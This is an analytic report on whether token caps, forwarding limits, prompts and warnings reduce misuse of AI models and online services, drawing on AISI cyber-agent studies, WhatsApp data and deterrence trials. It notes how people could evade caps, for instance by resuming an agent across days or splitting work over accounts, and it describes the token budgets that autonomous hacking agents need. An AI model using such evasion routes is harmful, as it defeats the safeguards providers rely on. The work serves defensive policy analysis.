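AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Halving the larger budget would lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%. A provider would have to cut the budget by 96% to bring the rate down to 5%.

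With the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average rate, 2 million tokens would cost about 40 cents. A $500 monthly cap would allow about 50 attempts at the larger limit, so it would restrict how many targets an attacker could try but would not make the agent noticeably worse at attacking any of them.

AI agents generally need more tokens for longer tasks. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time, though with a lot of variation. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

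AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which here means the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. For the best recent models on AISI's hacking exercises, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Cutting the budget by a factor of 20 therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of seven. A token budget limits capability because the model runs out of tokens before it can finish the longest tasks, though it can still complete short ones.

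How much a larger token budget helps a model depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of problems. All ten models that attempted the short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On difficult health questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. Harmful advice may well resemble the health questions more than the hacking exercises, in which case a token cap would barely reduce the quality of the advice.

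Feedback partly explains the difference. McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit repeated answers to a set of expert-level academic questions. This raised its success rate by 25 points when they told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. The hacking exercises always gave this feedback. Real intruders often get it too, because they can see whether they have broken in.

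A fixed token cap also becomes less restrictive as models improve. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. To stop attackers from achieving more under the cap, a provider would have to keep lowering it while legitimate customers were finding more uses for long runs.

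In these experiments, an agent that runs out of tokens has failed, but a customer who reaches a daily cap can continue the next day. The Changsha group's agents already saved their target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions. A cap of 5 million tokens a day would not prevent a 30-million-token attack, but would spread it over six days.

Six days is too long for some attacks. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from one stolen login credential to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours. If the same intrusion took a week, the victim would have much more time to notice it. A daily cap only delays someone searching for flaws in a product on their own computer, because they can wait.

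### Ord's argument about inference scaling

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) considers the implications for regulation if a model's capability depends on how much computing power each user applies. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training them with more computing power, and everyone who used a model got much the same performance. They now also improve results by using more computing power for each task when running the trained model, which is called inference. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much computing power for inference can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much for training.

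One consequence is that people who pay more get a more capable system. Another is that laws that single out models by the computing power used to train them can miss some that matter. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. Stolen and open-weight models also become less attractive for large-scale use, because whoever runs them still has to pay for the inference.

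The argument implies that capping how much inference a customer can use also limits how capable the model is for that customer. Caps might therefore improve safety even where the number of harmful outputs doesn't matter.

But Ord points out that some dangerous users need high performance on only a few tasks, such as acquiring information for a chemical or biological weapon. They can spend heavily on those tasks and nothing on others. A monthly cap works poorly against them because their total use may be lower than that of an ordinary business. A ceiling on each task would work better, but a user can split a task into parts that the provider may not recognise as related.

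Ord acknowledges that extra inference often stops helping beyond some point, and that further gains take substantial research and engineering. A cap set above the point where performance levels off, as it did on the health questions, has no effect on capability. The cyber results support his argument better, because *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found no levelling off up to 100 million tokens. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

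### Where a per-user cap could bind

The last column below assumes that the provider can recognise all of one user's traffic, however many accounts it comes from.

| Harm | Volume needed | Could a per-user cap bind? |
|---|---|---|
| One useful answer | From a single prompt to about an hour's use | Hardly ever |
| Long project with repeated help | Thousands of messages over several weeks in the bird flu case | Only if it is low enough to slow ordinary professional work |
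| Mass-produced articles | At least 8,913 in the French agency's case | Yes, though fewer articles may not mean less influence |
| Mass-produced short comments | Many per query | Only weakly, because the text is so short |
| Automated fraud | About 169,000 messages a day in the dating-app case | Yes for the whole network, but not for a single persona at 36 a day |
| Bulk copying of a model | Over 151 million exchanges in the largest known campaign | Yes |
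| Long autonomous agent run | At least 30 million tokens for a simulated 20-hour attack | Yes, but a daily cap mainly adds delay if the agent can resume |

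## What did WhatsApp's limits on forwarding achieve?

Mass-produced text does little harm if nobody sees it, and on messaging apps it often spreads when users forward it. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, which has more than two billion users, has restricted forwarding since 2018. The limits apply regardless of content, because end-to-end encryption allows only the sender's and recipients' devices to decrypt a message.

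### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp originally let a user forward a message to up to 256 chats at once. A chat can be with one person or a group, and groups then held up to 256 members. In July 2018 the company introduced a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, where rumours had contributed to about a dozen deaths in mob violence since May, according to the US journalism institute Poynter (2018). The company also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos in India (WhatsApp, *More changes to forwarding*, 2018). In January 2019 it extended the limit of five to all users.

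In April 2020 the company set a stricter limit for messages that had already been forwarded many times. According to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*, the app marks a message "Forwarded many times" once it has passed through a chain of five or more chats, and users can then forward it to only one chat at a time. By 2022 users could also forward a message that had been forwarded even once to only five chats, of which only one could be a group, according to Melo's doctoral thesis, *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2022).

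| Date | Most chats per forward | Most people reached if every chat is a group of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 256 | 65,536 |
| July 2018 | 20 (5 in India) | 5,120 (1,280 in India) |
| January 2019 | 5 | 1,280 |
| April 2020 | 1 for much-forwarded messages | 256 |

All these limits apply to a single act of forwarding, so a user can forward the same message again to another five chats. Someone who wants to reach 100 groups has to forward the message once under the original limit, five times under the limit of 20, and 20 times under the limit of five. The limits are therefore friction rather than usage caps.

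WhatsApp has also recently added usage caps aimed at messages to strangers. In October 2025 it was testing a monthly cap on messages to people who had not replied, according to The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp to limit unanswered messages in spam crackdown* (2025). WhatsApp did not disclose what the cap was. The same month it began counting a business's messages across all its phone numbers together, which Tech Economy, a Nigerian news site, describes as closing a loophole for companies that spread messages over several numbers. By October 2026 personal accounts could start only 150 new chats a month, according to Pulzo's *WhatsApp limita a 150 el número de chats nuevos* (2026). In December WhatsApp was testing keys for usernames, which Qureshi (2026), in *WhatsApp is Making it Harder for Strangers to Message You on iPhone*, describes as another measure against spam.

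### The company's figures

WhatsApp said in 2020 that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards worldwide by 25%. After it introduced the one-chat limit, a spokesperson said highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, a figure repeated in The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%*.

Those are large effects for such a small inconvenience, but they are only effects on how much people forwarded. WhatsApp can't read the messages, so it doesn't know whether the forwards it prevented were false, harmful or neither. It acknowledged that people also forward useful information, jokes and prayers. If a tenth of all forwards had been harmful, a 25% fall in the total could have removed all of the harmful ones or none of them.

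The figures are also imperfect measures of volume. WhatsApp introduced the one-chat limit in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, just after a significant increase in forwarding, so part of the 70% fall may have been the end of that surge. The company published no comparison with users who were not subject to the limit. And if someone saves a video and sends it as a new message, it no longer counts as a forward, so evasion would make the limit look more successful than it was.

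### Do much-forwarded messages contain more harm?

A limit that ignores content can still affect harmful messages more than others if the two spread differently. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, India, agreed to share messages sent in 5,953 of their groups between October 2023 and June 2024. A professional fact-checker examined all 2,019 items marked "Forwarded many times" in the first three months. The checker classed 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech, 116 as propaganda and 1,149 as normal, which included greetings, advertisements and religious messages.

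So up to 31% of these items were harmful by the researchers' definition. The share among all messages is presumably far lower, although nobody checked. Much-forwarded messages are also rare. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes a tool for collecting such data, found that they made up about 1% of messages in its Indian and Brazilian samples. The one-chat limit therefore applies to a small group of messages with an unusually high proportion of harmful ones, though it still restricts more than two harmless items for each harmful one.

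Harmful messages also spread further than others while the limits were in force. Liu and colleagues could see only about 2% of the groups in the area, so they used a model to estimate the rest. In the model, each group passes a message to *b* others, and this continues for *h* rounds. Misinformation had an average *b* of 3.68 and *h* of 4.86, compared with 3.47 and 4.77 for harmless viral items. In the version published in 2026, Liu and colleagues report that harmful viral content reached almost five times as many users as normal content.

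Most of that gap seems to come from comparing viral messages with ordinary ones. A tree with the averages for misinformation contains about 770 groups, compared with about 530 for harmless viral items and about 170 for unlabelled messages. The data also begin after the limits were introduced, so they cannot show whether the limits narrowed the gap.

### Simulating the spread of an image

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the limits on real networks of groups. They joined public groups that discussed politics, using invitation links posted online, and collected messages from 60 days before a national election to 15 days after it.

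| Country | Groups | Users | Distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 414 | 17,465 | 258,000 |
| India | 5,839 | 362,739 | 509,000 |
| Indonesia | 217 | 8,388 | 16,000 |

The data show which users belong to several groups and can therefore carry an image from one group to another. The simulation uses a model from the study of disease, in which each user is susceptible (has not seen the image), exposed (has seen it but not shared it) or infected (has shared it).

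1. The program picks one user at random to be infected.
2. That user shares the image with at most φ of their groups, where φ is the forwarding limit.
3. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed.
4. In each round, every exposed user has some chance of becoming infected and sharing the image in turn.
5. The rounds continue until every user is infected.

Melo's thesis gives the underlying equations, where *S*, *E* and *I* are the susceptible, exposed and infected users:

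d*S*/d*t* = −β*IS*

d*E*/d*t* = β*IS* − α*E*

d*I*/d*t* = α*E*

Here β sets how fast infected users expose others, and α, the image's "virality", sets how readily exposed users start to share it. The program applies the limit φ when an infected user chooses groups, so φ does not appear in the equations.

With α and β both at 0.1, about 60 rounds were enough to reach the whole network whether the forwarding limit φ was 5, 20 or 256. Melo and colleagues then varied α from 0.001 to 1 and measured how long it took to infect everyone. They report in their results that limits slowed the spread about tenfold, but in their conclusion they put the slowdown at up to a hundredfold, comparing a limit of five with the original 256. Highly viral images still reached everyone quickly.

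The slowdown appeared mostly in the Indian data. In the Brazilian and Indonesian data, few users belonged to more than five groups, so a limit of five rarely restricted anyone's forwarding. In a thesis, Melo repeats the simulation with a limit of one and finds a substantial delay in all three countries, because many people belong to at least two groups. A person in only one group would hardly notice any of these limits.

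Limits didn't stop the spread in the model partly because it assumes that infected users never recover or lose interest. The image therefore always reaches everyone eventually, and a limit can only change how long that takes. But 80% of real images shared at least twice lasted no more than two days, so a tenfold delay could greatly reduce how many people ever see them.

Melo and colleagues ran a version in which an image dies out after a set time. An image that lasted 100 rounds still exposed more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 infected almost all of them. But they ran this version only with a forwarding limit of five, so we can't tell how many more people the image would have reached under a limit of 20 or 256.

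Another version based each delay on the timing of real images. In India, with a limit of five, 60% of users had seen the image within 200 minutes. In Brazil, about half were infected within two days, while in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80%.

Delay is more useful if someone uses the time to act. The thesis adds fact-checking to the model as a vaccine that makes users immune. When users became immune at the same rate as exposed users began sharing, the spread stopped quickly. Even at a hundredth of that rate, the image no longer reached everyone. A forwarding limit gives fact-checkers more time to work, much as slowing a misuse project gives an AI provider time to fix a published jailbreak.

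### Saving, resending and the broken counter

WhatsApp enforces the one-chat limit with a counter hidden in each message. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that the counter goes up whenever someone forwards the message, and that it does not record who sent it. This works without breaking the encryption, but the count applies to only one copy of the message, and WhatsApp cannot tell whether another copy has the same content.

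A user can therefore reset the count by saving a photo and sending it as if it were new. Poynter reported in 2018 that fact-checkers in Brazil had seen people do this to remove the "Forwarded" label. Copying and pasting does the same for text. Each copy of a message also keeps its own count. If a message is forwarded to five groups and one member of each forwards it to five more, there have been 30 forwards, but the count is one on the first five copies and two on the other 25.

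*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the label failed to appear in about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. The messages date from five months around the 2022 presidential election, according to an earlier account of the work in Melo's thesis. The researchers could see what group members saw, so they matched copies of the same file by content.

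The thesis found 136,924 photos, videos, recordings and documents that had received the "Forwarded many times" label at least once. These items appeared 1,037,113 times in total, and 612,855 of those appearances (59%) lacked the label. The thesis gives 69% in its summary, but its own counts yield 59%. Of the items shared more than 100 times, 14% never received the label. Images went unlabelled more often than audio recordings.

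Melo and colleagues correctly conclude that users can easily circumvent the restrictions, but the 59% includes appearances that involved no evasion. WhatsApp deliberately leaves any message unlabelled for its first few forwards. Some items enter the app afresh because several people found the same picture on the web. Someone who saves a photo and sends it from their gallery may not know that a limit exists. The study shows that most appearances of viral items were outside the strictest limit, but not how many of the senders meant to avoid it.

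The groups are also unusual because their members joined to discuss politics and many were activists. In another case from Brazil, the education minister claimed in 2019 that universities were full of debauchery, and people began sharing old photographs of naked students as evidence. Sharing of the photographs rose by 950% within 24 hours, according to Poynter (2019), even though the five-chat limit was in force.

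Organised campaigns have more ways than ordinary users to reach many people without the forward button. Poynter cites reports that companies paid for mass WhatsApp messages during Brazil's 2018 election, and that activists may have used illegally acquired lists of phone numbers and foreign SIM cards to get round restrictions on spam. In 2019, after WhatsApp had cut the forwarding limit to five, its broadcast function still let a user send a message to 256 contacts at once.

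The label on forwarded messages might matter even where the forwarding limit fails, if it made readers more sceptical. But an earlier study based on 102 interviews found that users often misunderstand the label, and Loughborough University's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024), which draws on a survey of 2,000 people in the UK, supports that finding. There is better evidence for a separate measure, prompts shown before a person shares something.

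### Capping relays or recipients

The simulations treat every message as equally bad at every stage. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2020) instead examines how true messages become distorted as people pass them on, and asks whether a service that can't check facts could still make what people hear more accurate.

In the model, a message is one of two claims, such as "the town's water is safe" or "the town's water is unsafe." Each person who hears it passes it on with probability *p*. Each time it is passed on, the message may flip to the other claim, at a rate that can depend on which claim it was. Let μ be the larger of the two flip rates, ν the smaller, and *M* = 1 − μ − ν.

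Suppose the water is safe, "safe" turns into "unsafe" in 10% of relays, and "unsafe" turns back into "safe" in 3%. After one relay, 90% of surviving messages are correct. After seven relays 52% are, and after 20 only 28%. The tendency to flip towards "unsafe" eventually outweighs what the original source said. Messages are more likely to be true than false up to a distance of

*T*\* = [log(1/2) + log(1 − ν/μ)] / log *M*

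which is 7.5 relays here. A service that could cap the number of relays would stop messages at seven, and everyone could then trust the majority of what they heard. Jackson and colleagues find no reason to limit recipients as well in that case. More recipients would simply mean more sources, all of them fairly close.

But to cap relays, a service has to follow a message through its whole life, and it may not be able to distinguish an altered copy from a new message. It can more easily cap recipients. If each person sends to *d* others, the number of messages that arrive from *t* relays away is proportional to (*dp*)^*t*. With *p* = 0.2 and ten recipients, that number doubles with each relay, so a reader hears mostly from distant sources whose messages are badly garbled. With fewer recipients the balance shifts towards nearby sources. True messages outnumber false ones on average if *d* is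 below

*d*\* = (1 − 2μ) / (*pM*)

which is 4.6 recipients with these numbers. At that point *dp* is 0.92, so each further relay contributes slightly fewer messages than the one before.

A cap on recipients is cruder than a cap on relays because it also removes accurate messages from nearby. It improves accuracy only because it removes a larger share of the distant ones. WhatsApp's one-chat rule combines the two approaches by cutting the number of recipients once a message has been relayed a certain number of times. The rule does not cap the relays themselves, because the message can still pass from one chat to the next indefinitely.

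Jackson and colleagues note that WhatsApp's limit of five is in line with their results. But it is a coincidence that their model's limit, 4.6, is so close to five. If people passed on a tenth of what they heard instead of a fifth, the model's limit would be 9.2.

A more serious limitation is the model's assumption that sources mostly start with the truth and that errors build up as messages are passed on. If a political campaign invents a story and posts it in hundreds of groups, the story will reach people intact through short chains. The theory is therefore a good reason to limit forwarding where rumours grow by accident, but a much weaker one where somebody is lying on purpose.

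### Chains of people and single users

Forwarding limits can have a large effect because the reductions multiply with each round. Suppose everyone who receives a message sends it to four new people. The fifth round then reaches 4⁵ = 1,024 people. If a limit cuts each person's forwards from four to two, the fifth round reaches 2⁵ = 32 people, a reduction of 97%. If the average number of new people each recipient forwards to falls below one, the chain dies out.

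A cap on AI queries has no such multiplier. If a provider halves a fraudster's query allowance, the fraudster gets half as many scam messages. Someone who needs only one answer still gets it. To reduce one user's output by 97%, a provider would have to cut that user's allowance by 97%, and under a uniform cap every legitimate customer would have the same allowance.

A forwarding chain also depends on many people being willing to take part. Most of them have little stake in the message, and the extra effort of forwarding it several times may be enough to make them stop. But a person who sets out to misuse an AI model needs nobody else's cooperation, so the friction has to discourage that person, who is probably more determined than somebody passing on a rumour to a family group.

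Forwarding limits and AI usage caps also differ in whom they restrict. Melo's simulations suggest that forwarding limits mainly restrict the minority of users who belong to many groups and connect distant parts of the network. Heavy use of an AI model is a poorer guide to whom to restrict. The researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu used it at about the rate of a busy programmer.

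The cap of 150 new chats a month is a closer parallel to an AI usage cap, because it limits what one account can do without relying on a chain of forwards. Like an AI usage cap, it can be evaded by spreading activity across accounts. The personas in the dating-app network had about five victims each, so if they had worked through separate WhatsApp accounts, the typical one would have been well below the cap. WhatsApp's decision to count all of a business's phone numbers together addresses this for registered businesses, but not for people who hide the connection between their accounts.

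Propaganda written with an AI model still has to reach readers, and a messaging app's forwarding limits can slow its spread whichever model produced it. The limits do nothing about malicious code, stolen passwords or laboratory advice, which can cause harm without an audience.

Unlike WhatsApp, AI providers can usually examine the queries they receive, as Anthropic did when it counted the dating network's messages. A provider that introduced a cap could therefore measure how much harmful and legitimate use each changed, which WhatsApp's figures of 25% and 70% don't show.

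## Do prompts, warnings and pauses reduce harmful behaviour online?

A safeguard can reduce how much people send without reducing the share of it that is harmful. WhatsApp could measure only how much people sent. Some experiments on prompts, warnings and pauses measured both, because the researchers could see what people posted.

Suppose a measure prevents a fraction *b* of harmful posts and a fraction *g* of harmless ones. If the harmful share was *h* before and *h*′ afterwards, then

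*h*′/(1 − *h*′) = [(1 − *b*)/(1 − *g*)] × *h*/(1 − *h*)

The quantity falls if either *b* or *g* is above zero, but selection improves only if *b* is larger than *g*. A measure must meet that same condition to count as a safeguard.

Undirected friction, such as a delay before every post, imposes the same burden whatever someone is about to send. It can still reduce the share of posts that are harmful if harmful posts are more often impulsive, or if the pause makes people judge what they are sending. A service can also show a prompt only when it suspects harm, but this requires a way to detect harm.

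### Pauses before sharing news

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its sharing button to first invite users to add their own comment. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) analysed more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that the change significantly reduced sharing. Sharing fell more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones, and conservative users responded less to the change. Visits to the outlets' websites also fell.

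In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Ershov and Morales (2021) also compared outlets by how factual they were and found that sharing on Twitter fell more for the more factual ones. If that holds for individual stories as well, *g* was larger than *b* and the change made the mix worse. Facebook altered its news feed algorithm before the same election to make some content less visible, and sharing there fell more for the less factual outlets. Facebook could target particular content, whereas Twitter left the decision to its users, and those who shared less may have been careful people who already shared better sources. Neither company randomised its change, though, and an election campaign also affects what people share.

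Results from online experiments are more encouraging. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, showed 501 paid participants 24 political headlines, half of them false, and asked them to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each one. About half the participants first had to explain how they knew that the headline was true or false. This group rated false headlines 1.79 on average, compared with 2.11 in the control group. The averages for true headlines were almost identical, at 2.20 and 2.17, so the pause made participants less willing to share false headlines, apparently without making them less willing to share true ones.

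Jahanbakhsh (2021) tested similar requests on 1,668 people, who had to assess a story's accuracy or give a reason for their assessment. Both requests reduced the sharing of false content more than the sharing of true content, which also fell, so a smaller proportion of the content people shared was false.

Unlike the Twitter change, which asked for a comment of any kind, these prompts directed attention to whether the story was true. Another difference is that Fazio measured only what people said they would share, moments after the prompt. Headlines that people say they would share tend to be shared more on Twitter, but this doesn't show that the prompt would work there. The participants also had nothing to gain from spreading a falsehood.

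### A simulation of friction with and without learning

Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues explored the same distinction in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), using an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple programs stand in for people. The model has 1,000 agents, each with a feed of the 15 latest posts from the agents it follows. Every post has a quality value and an engagement value, both between 0 and 1. The model draws the two independently and makes low values more common, so each averages a third.

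1. When an agent acts, it writes a new post half of the time. Otherwise it tries to reshare one from its feed.
2. With probability *f*, friction stops the reshare.
3. If nothing stops it, the agent picks a post with probability proportional to engagement.
4. An agent that has met friction before may have learned from it. With probability *ℓ*, it picks in proportion to quality instead.

If a feed has two posts, one with engagement 0.8 and quality 0.2 and the other with the values reversed, an agent that has not learned reshares the first post 80% of the time, compared with 20% for an agent that has learned.

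Without learning, friction reduced the number of posts but couldn't raise their average quality, because it stops the reshare before the agent has picked a post. With *f* at 0.1 and perfect learning, average quality rose by more than a third, to about 0.47. When agents applied what they had learned only half the time, it reached 0.41. Friction above 0.1 brought no further gain, and high friction lowered quality because agents that had learned to choose well seldom got to share anything.

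The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that a prompt teaches people to recognise quality and that they then prefer it. This is reasonable for someone who shares a false story by mistake, but not for a propagandist, who already knows the story is false, or a fraudster, who has no wish to send better messages. Only the part of the model that reduces quantity applies to deliberate misuse.

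### Prompts and warnings against abuse

Twitter tested a more narrowly aimed prompt in a randomised trial of 219,052 users from 26 February to 8 April 2021 (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021, *Reconsidering Tweets*). An algorithm scored English-language replies when users tried to post them. If a reply looked offensive, users in the treatment group saw a box, at most twice a day, that let them edit the reply, delete it or post it anyway. The control group, which was almost the same size, never saw the box.

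Treated users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies over the six weeks, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 sent by control users. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so offensive replies made up 2.9% of the total for treated users and 3.1% for control users, a small but real improvement in what users chose to send.

Few people would have seen the prompt over an innocent remark, mainly because the algorithm that triggered it was selective. Before the trial, outside reviewers looked at 1,929 replies that met Twitter's criteria and judged 95% of them toxic.

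Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 made the reply less offensive and three made it more so. Another 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and 23 changed nothing of substance. About 17% of prompts therefore led users to drop the reply or tone it down. The total number of offensive replies fell by much less, partly because treated users triggered only about two prompts each but sent nearly six offensive replies each, most of them without a prompt.

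Some of the effect carried over to later replies. In the treatment group, 8,232 users wrote at least five replies that qualified for a prompt, compared with 9,450 in the control group. Katsaros and colleagues report a 20% difference in their discussion, but these counts differ by 12.9%. Other people's responses to the prompted replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive.

Twitter used the same algorithm to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies. Users could have learned to avoid the words it flagged without becoming more polite, so the true effect may be smaller than 6.4%.

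More encouragingly, users who went on to receive five or more prompts cancelled 11% of their first prompted replies, the same rate as users who only ever received one. But many of these users, unlike someone carrying out a plan, had probably lost their temper, and the prompt gave them a chance to calm down.

*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) describes another randomised trial, in which people were warned before they had broken any rule. It took place on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where mostly young people chat through avatars. A machine-learning model identified players who were likely to break the rules on sexual grooming or to be targeted by someone who did. Between February and June 2022, the operator messaged up to 200 of these players a day, warning them that they were playing in a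 similar way to people who had got into trouble and repeating the rules against sharing contact details, arranging to meet and sending pictures of themselves. A control group of equally high-risk players received no message, and the two groups together had about 25,700 players.

The messages reduced both violations and victimisation among women for 12 weeks, but had only a limited effect on men, whom the model had rated as higher risk. The messages did not noticeably reduce the number of days players used the app, so they seem to have discouraged very little legitimate use.

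### Warnings to people looking for illegal material

People who look for sexual images of children generally know that it is wrong, so experiments that show them warnings are closer to the problem of deterring intentional misuse.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised experiments with honeypots, fake targets set up to observe people who try to use them. The researchers ran a fitness website aimed at young Australian men and advertised fake pornography sites on it. Some men who clicked went straight to the fake site's front page, and others saw a full-screen warning first.

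For legal and ethical reasons, none of the sites advertised anything illegal. The first site advertised "barely legal" pornography. Of 100 men who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter it, compared with 50% of the 180 who saw a message about police monitoring or the law.

The second experiment ran from August 2019 to March 2020. The site offered free access to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and the warning told them that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a short animation of a man being arrested.

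| Group | Clicked the advertisement | Reached the site | Tried to enter | Share of all who tried | Share of arrivals who tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 | 60% | 64% |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 | 43% | 78% |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 | 38% | 80% |

The warnings reduced attempts to enter by 17 and 22 percentage points, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Men who went past a warning were more likely to try to enter than men who never saw one (last column), presumably because the warning had already deterred the less committed.

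These are large effects for a single page of text. But the men who saw a warning also had to click through an extra screen, and no group saw a blank screen with the same button, so the extra step may explain some of the effect. Clicking on an advertisement also shows less determination than searching for something, and the researchers could not follow the men to other sites.

Evidence from real services covers far more people but has weaker comparisons. In February 2021, Pornhub began showing UK users a warning when they searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse material. In March 2022, it added a scripted chatbot that referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 4.4 million warnings up to August 2023. Of the 2.18 million sessions that triggered a warning between May 2022 and April 2023,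 82% triggered only one.

The 82% does not measure deterrence, because the evaluation has no data from before the warning and some people would have made only one such search anyway. The figure also counts sessions rather than people. Anyone who returned in a private browsing window could have started a new session, and the data would then show one person who persisted as two who stopped.

Pornhub switched the chatbot off for about four weeks in July 2023, which allows a better comparison. Searches that triggered the warning made up 0.101% of UK searches in July 2021, when there was only a warning, and 0.080% in July 2022, when there was also a chatbot. The figure was 0.088% in July 2023, with the chatbot off. These figures are consistent with the chatbot having a modest effect, but such searches were declining over the whole period, and Pornhub had rewritten the warning twice in the preceding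 two months.

Most people who saw the warning stayed on the site and watched legal videos, which is a fairly good outcome if they did not also look elsewhere. A small group was unaffected. In sessions with eight or more warnings, searches were at least as likely to trigger one in the last quarter of the session as in the first.

In February 2025, Google replaced a notice about how to report child sexual abuse material with one that stressed the consequences of seeking it and offered confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.07 million search sessions over 17 weeks. It used the difference-in-differences method to compare nine countries that received the new notice with five that never had one. The new notice reduced the share of sessions with a further search for such material by 3.8 percentage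 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on an offer of help.

Google had less than four weeks of data from before the change, and news stories about abuse cases distorted the comparison for about two weeks. The study also followed people only within a session, so, as Umbach and colleagues point out, it could not distinguish someone who gave up after seeing the notice from someone who immediately switched to an anonymous browser.

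*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, which found no detectable deterrence. It covered 19.6 million searches over 140 days in 2025, of which 3.1 million contained banned terms. Ahmia already blocked those searches and showed a page with links to help. Halfway through, it switched to a new page with nine messages in rotation. Clicks on the links rose from 8.73% of warnings to 15.67%. Some of that increase came from the new layout, since even the neutral message on the new page got 12.17% on days when Ahmia assigned messages at random. The share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the odds to a 13% rise.

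The results of these studies aren't directly comparable. The honeypot experiments, in which warnings deterred curious men on a fitness site, compared a warning with no warning, while the Google and Ahmia studies compared a new warning with an old one. The small effect on Google users and the lack of effect on the dark web therefore show only how much better wording and design added. The original notices may have deterred many people before the studies began. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, searches for abuse material on Ahmia fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while its total traffic doubled.

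People's accounts of warnings depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) includes a survey of over 6,000 people who were looking for abuse material. Of those who had seen a warning, three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it, yet they were evidently still searching. In the interview study *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most of the offenders had never seen a deterrence message, and those who had seen one online had closed or ignored it. Like the interviews with paracetamol patients, both sources leave out people who stopped for good after a warning.

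### What happens when people see the same prompt again

People tend to respond less to something they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. In Twitter's trial, users became more likely to post a reply unchanged with each prompt, up to the fifth. Katsaros and colleagues found the same rise among users who received the same total number of prompts, so it was not simply because stubborn users received more of them. Part of the rise may be because people who heeded the first prompts later wrote offensive replies only when they meant them. On Pornhub, requests to the chatbot for information about support fell faster than the number of sessions in which it appeared.

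Other effects lasted longer. Google's new notice took about two weeks to have a measurable effect, which settled after about seven weeks and was still present at 14 weeks. On Ahmia, the click rate showed no clear decline over 70 days. Pigg Party's messages worked on women for 12 weeks, with at least nine days between messages to the same person. Protect Children recommends that services rotate their messages to reduce habituation. This is sensible, but none of these trials compared a rotating message with a fixed one over a long period.

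Frequent prompts would be a problem for an AI service, because heavy users send far more queries than most people send offensive tweets. If Claude had asked the bird flu researcher to reconsider before every message, the researcher would have seen the question thousands of times. A prompt has to be rare to keep people's attention, so the provider has to decide which queries should trigger one.

### AI chat and automated users

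All these trials took place on social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so applying them to AI chat takes some judgement. They are most relevant to people who act on impulse, such as someone who asks a chatbot to write a vicious message to a former partner. Prompts, warnings and pauses are much less promising against a project that lasts for weeks, such as the one in Yemen, where the missile developers already had plenty of time to reconsider between tests.

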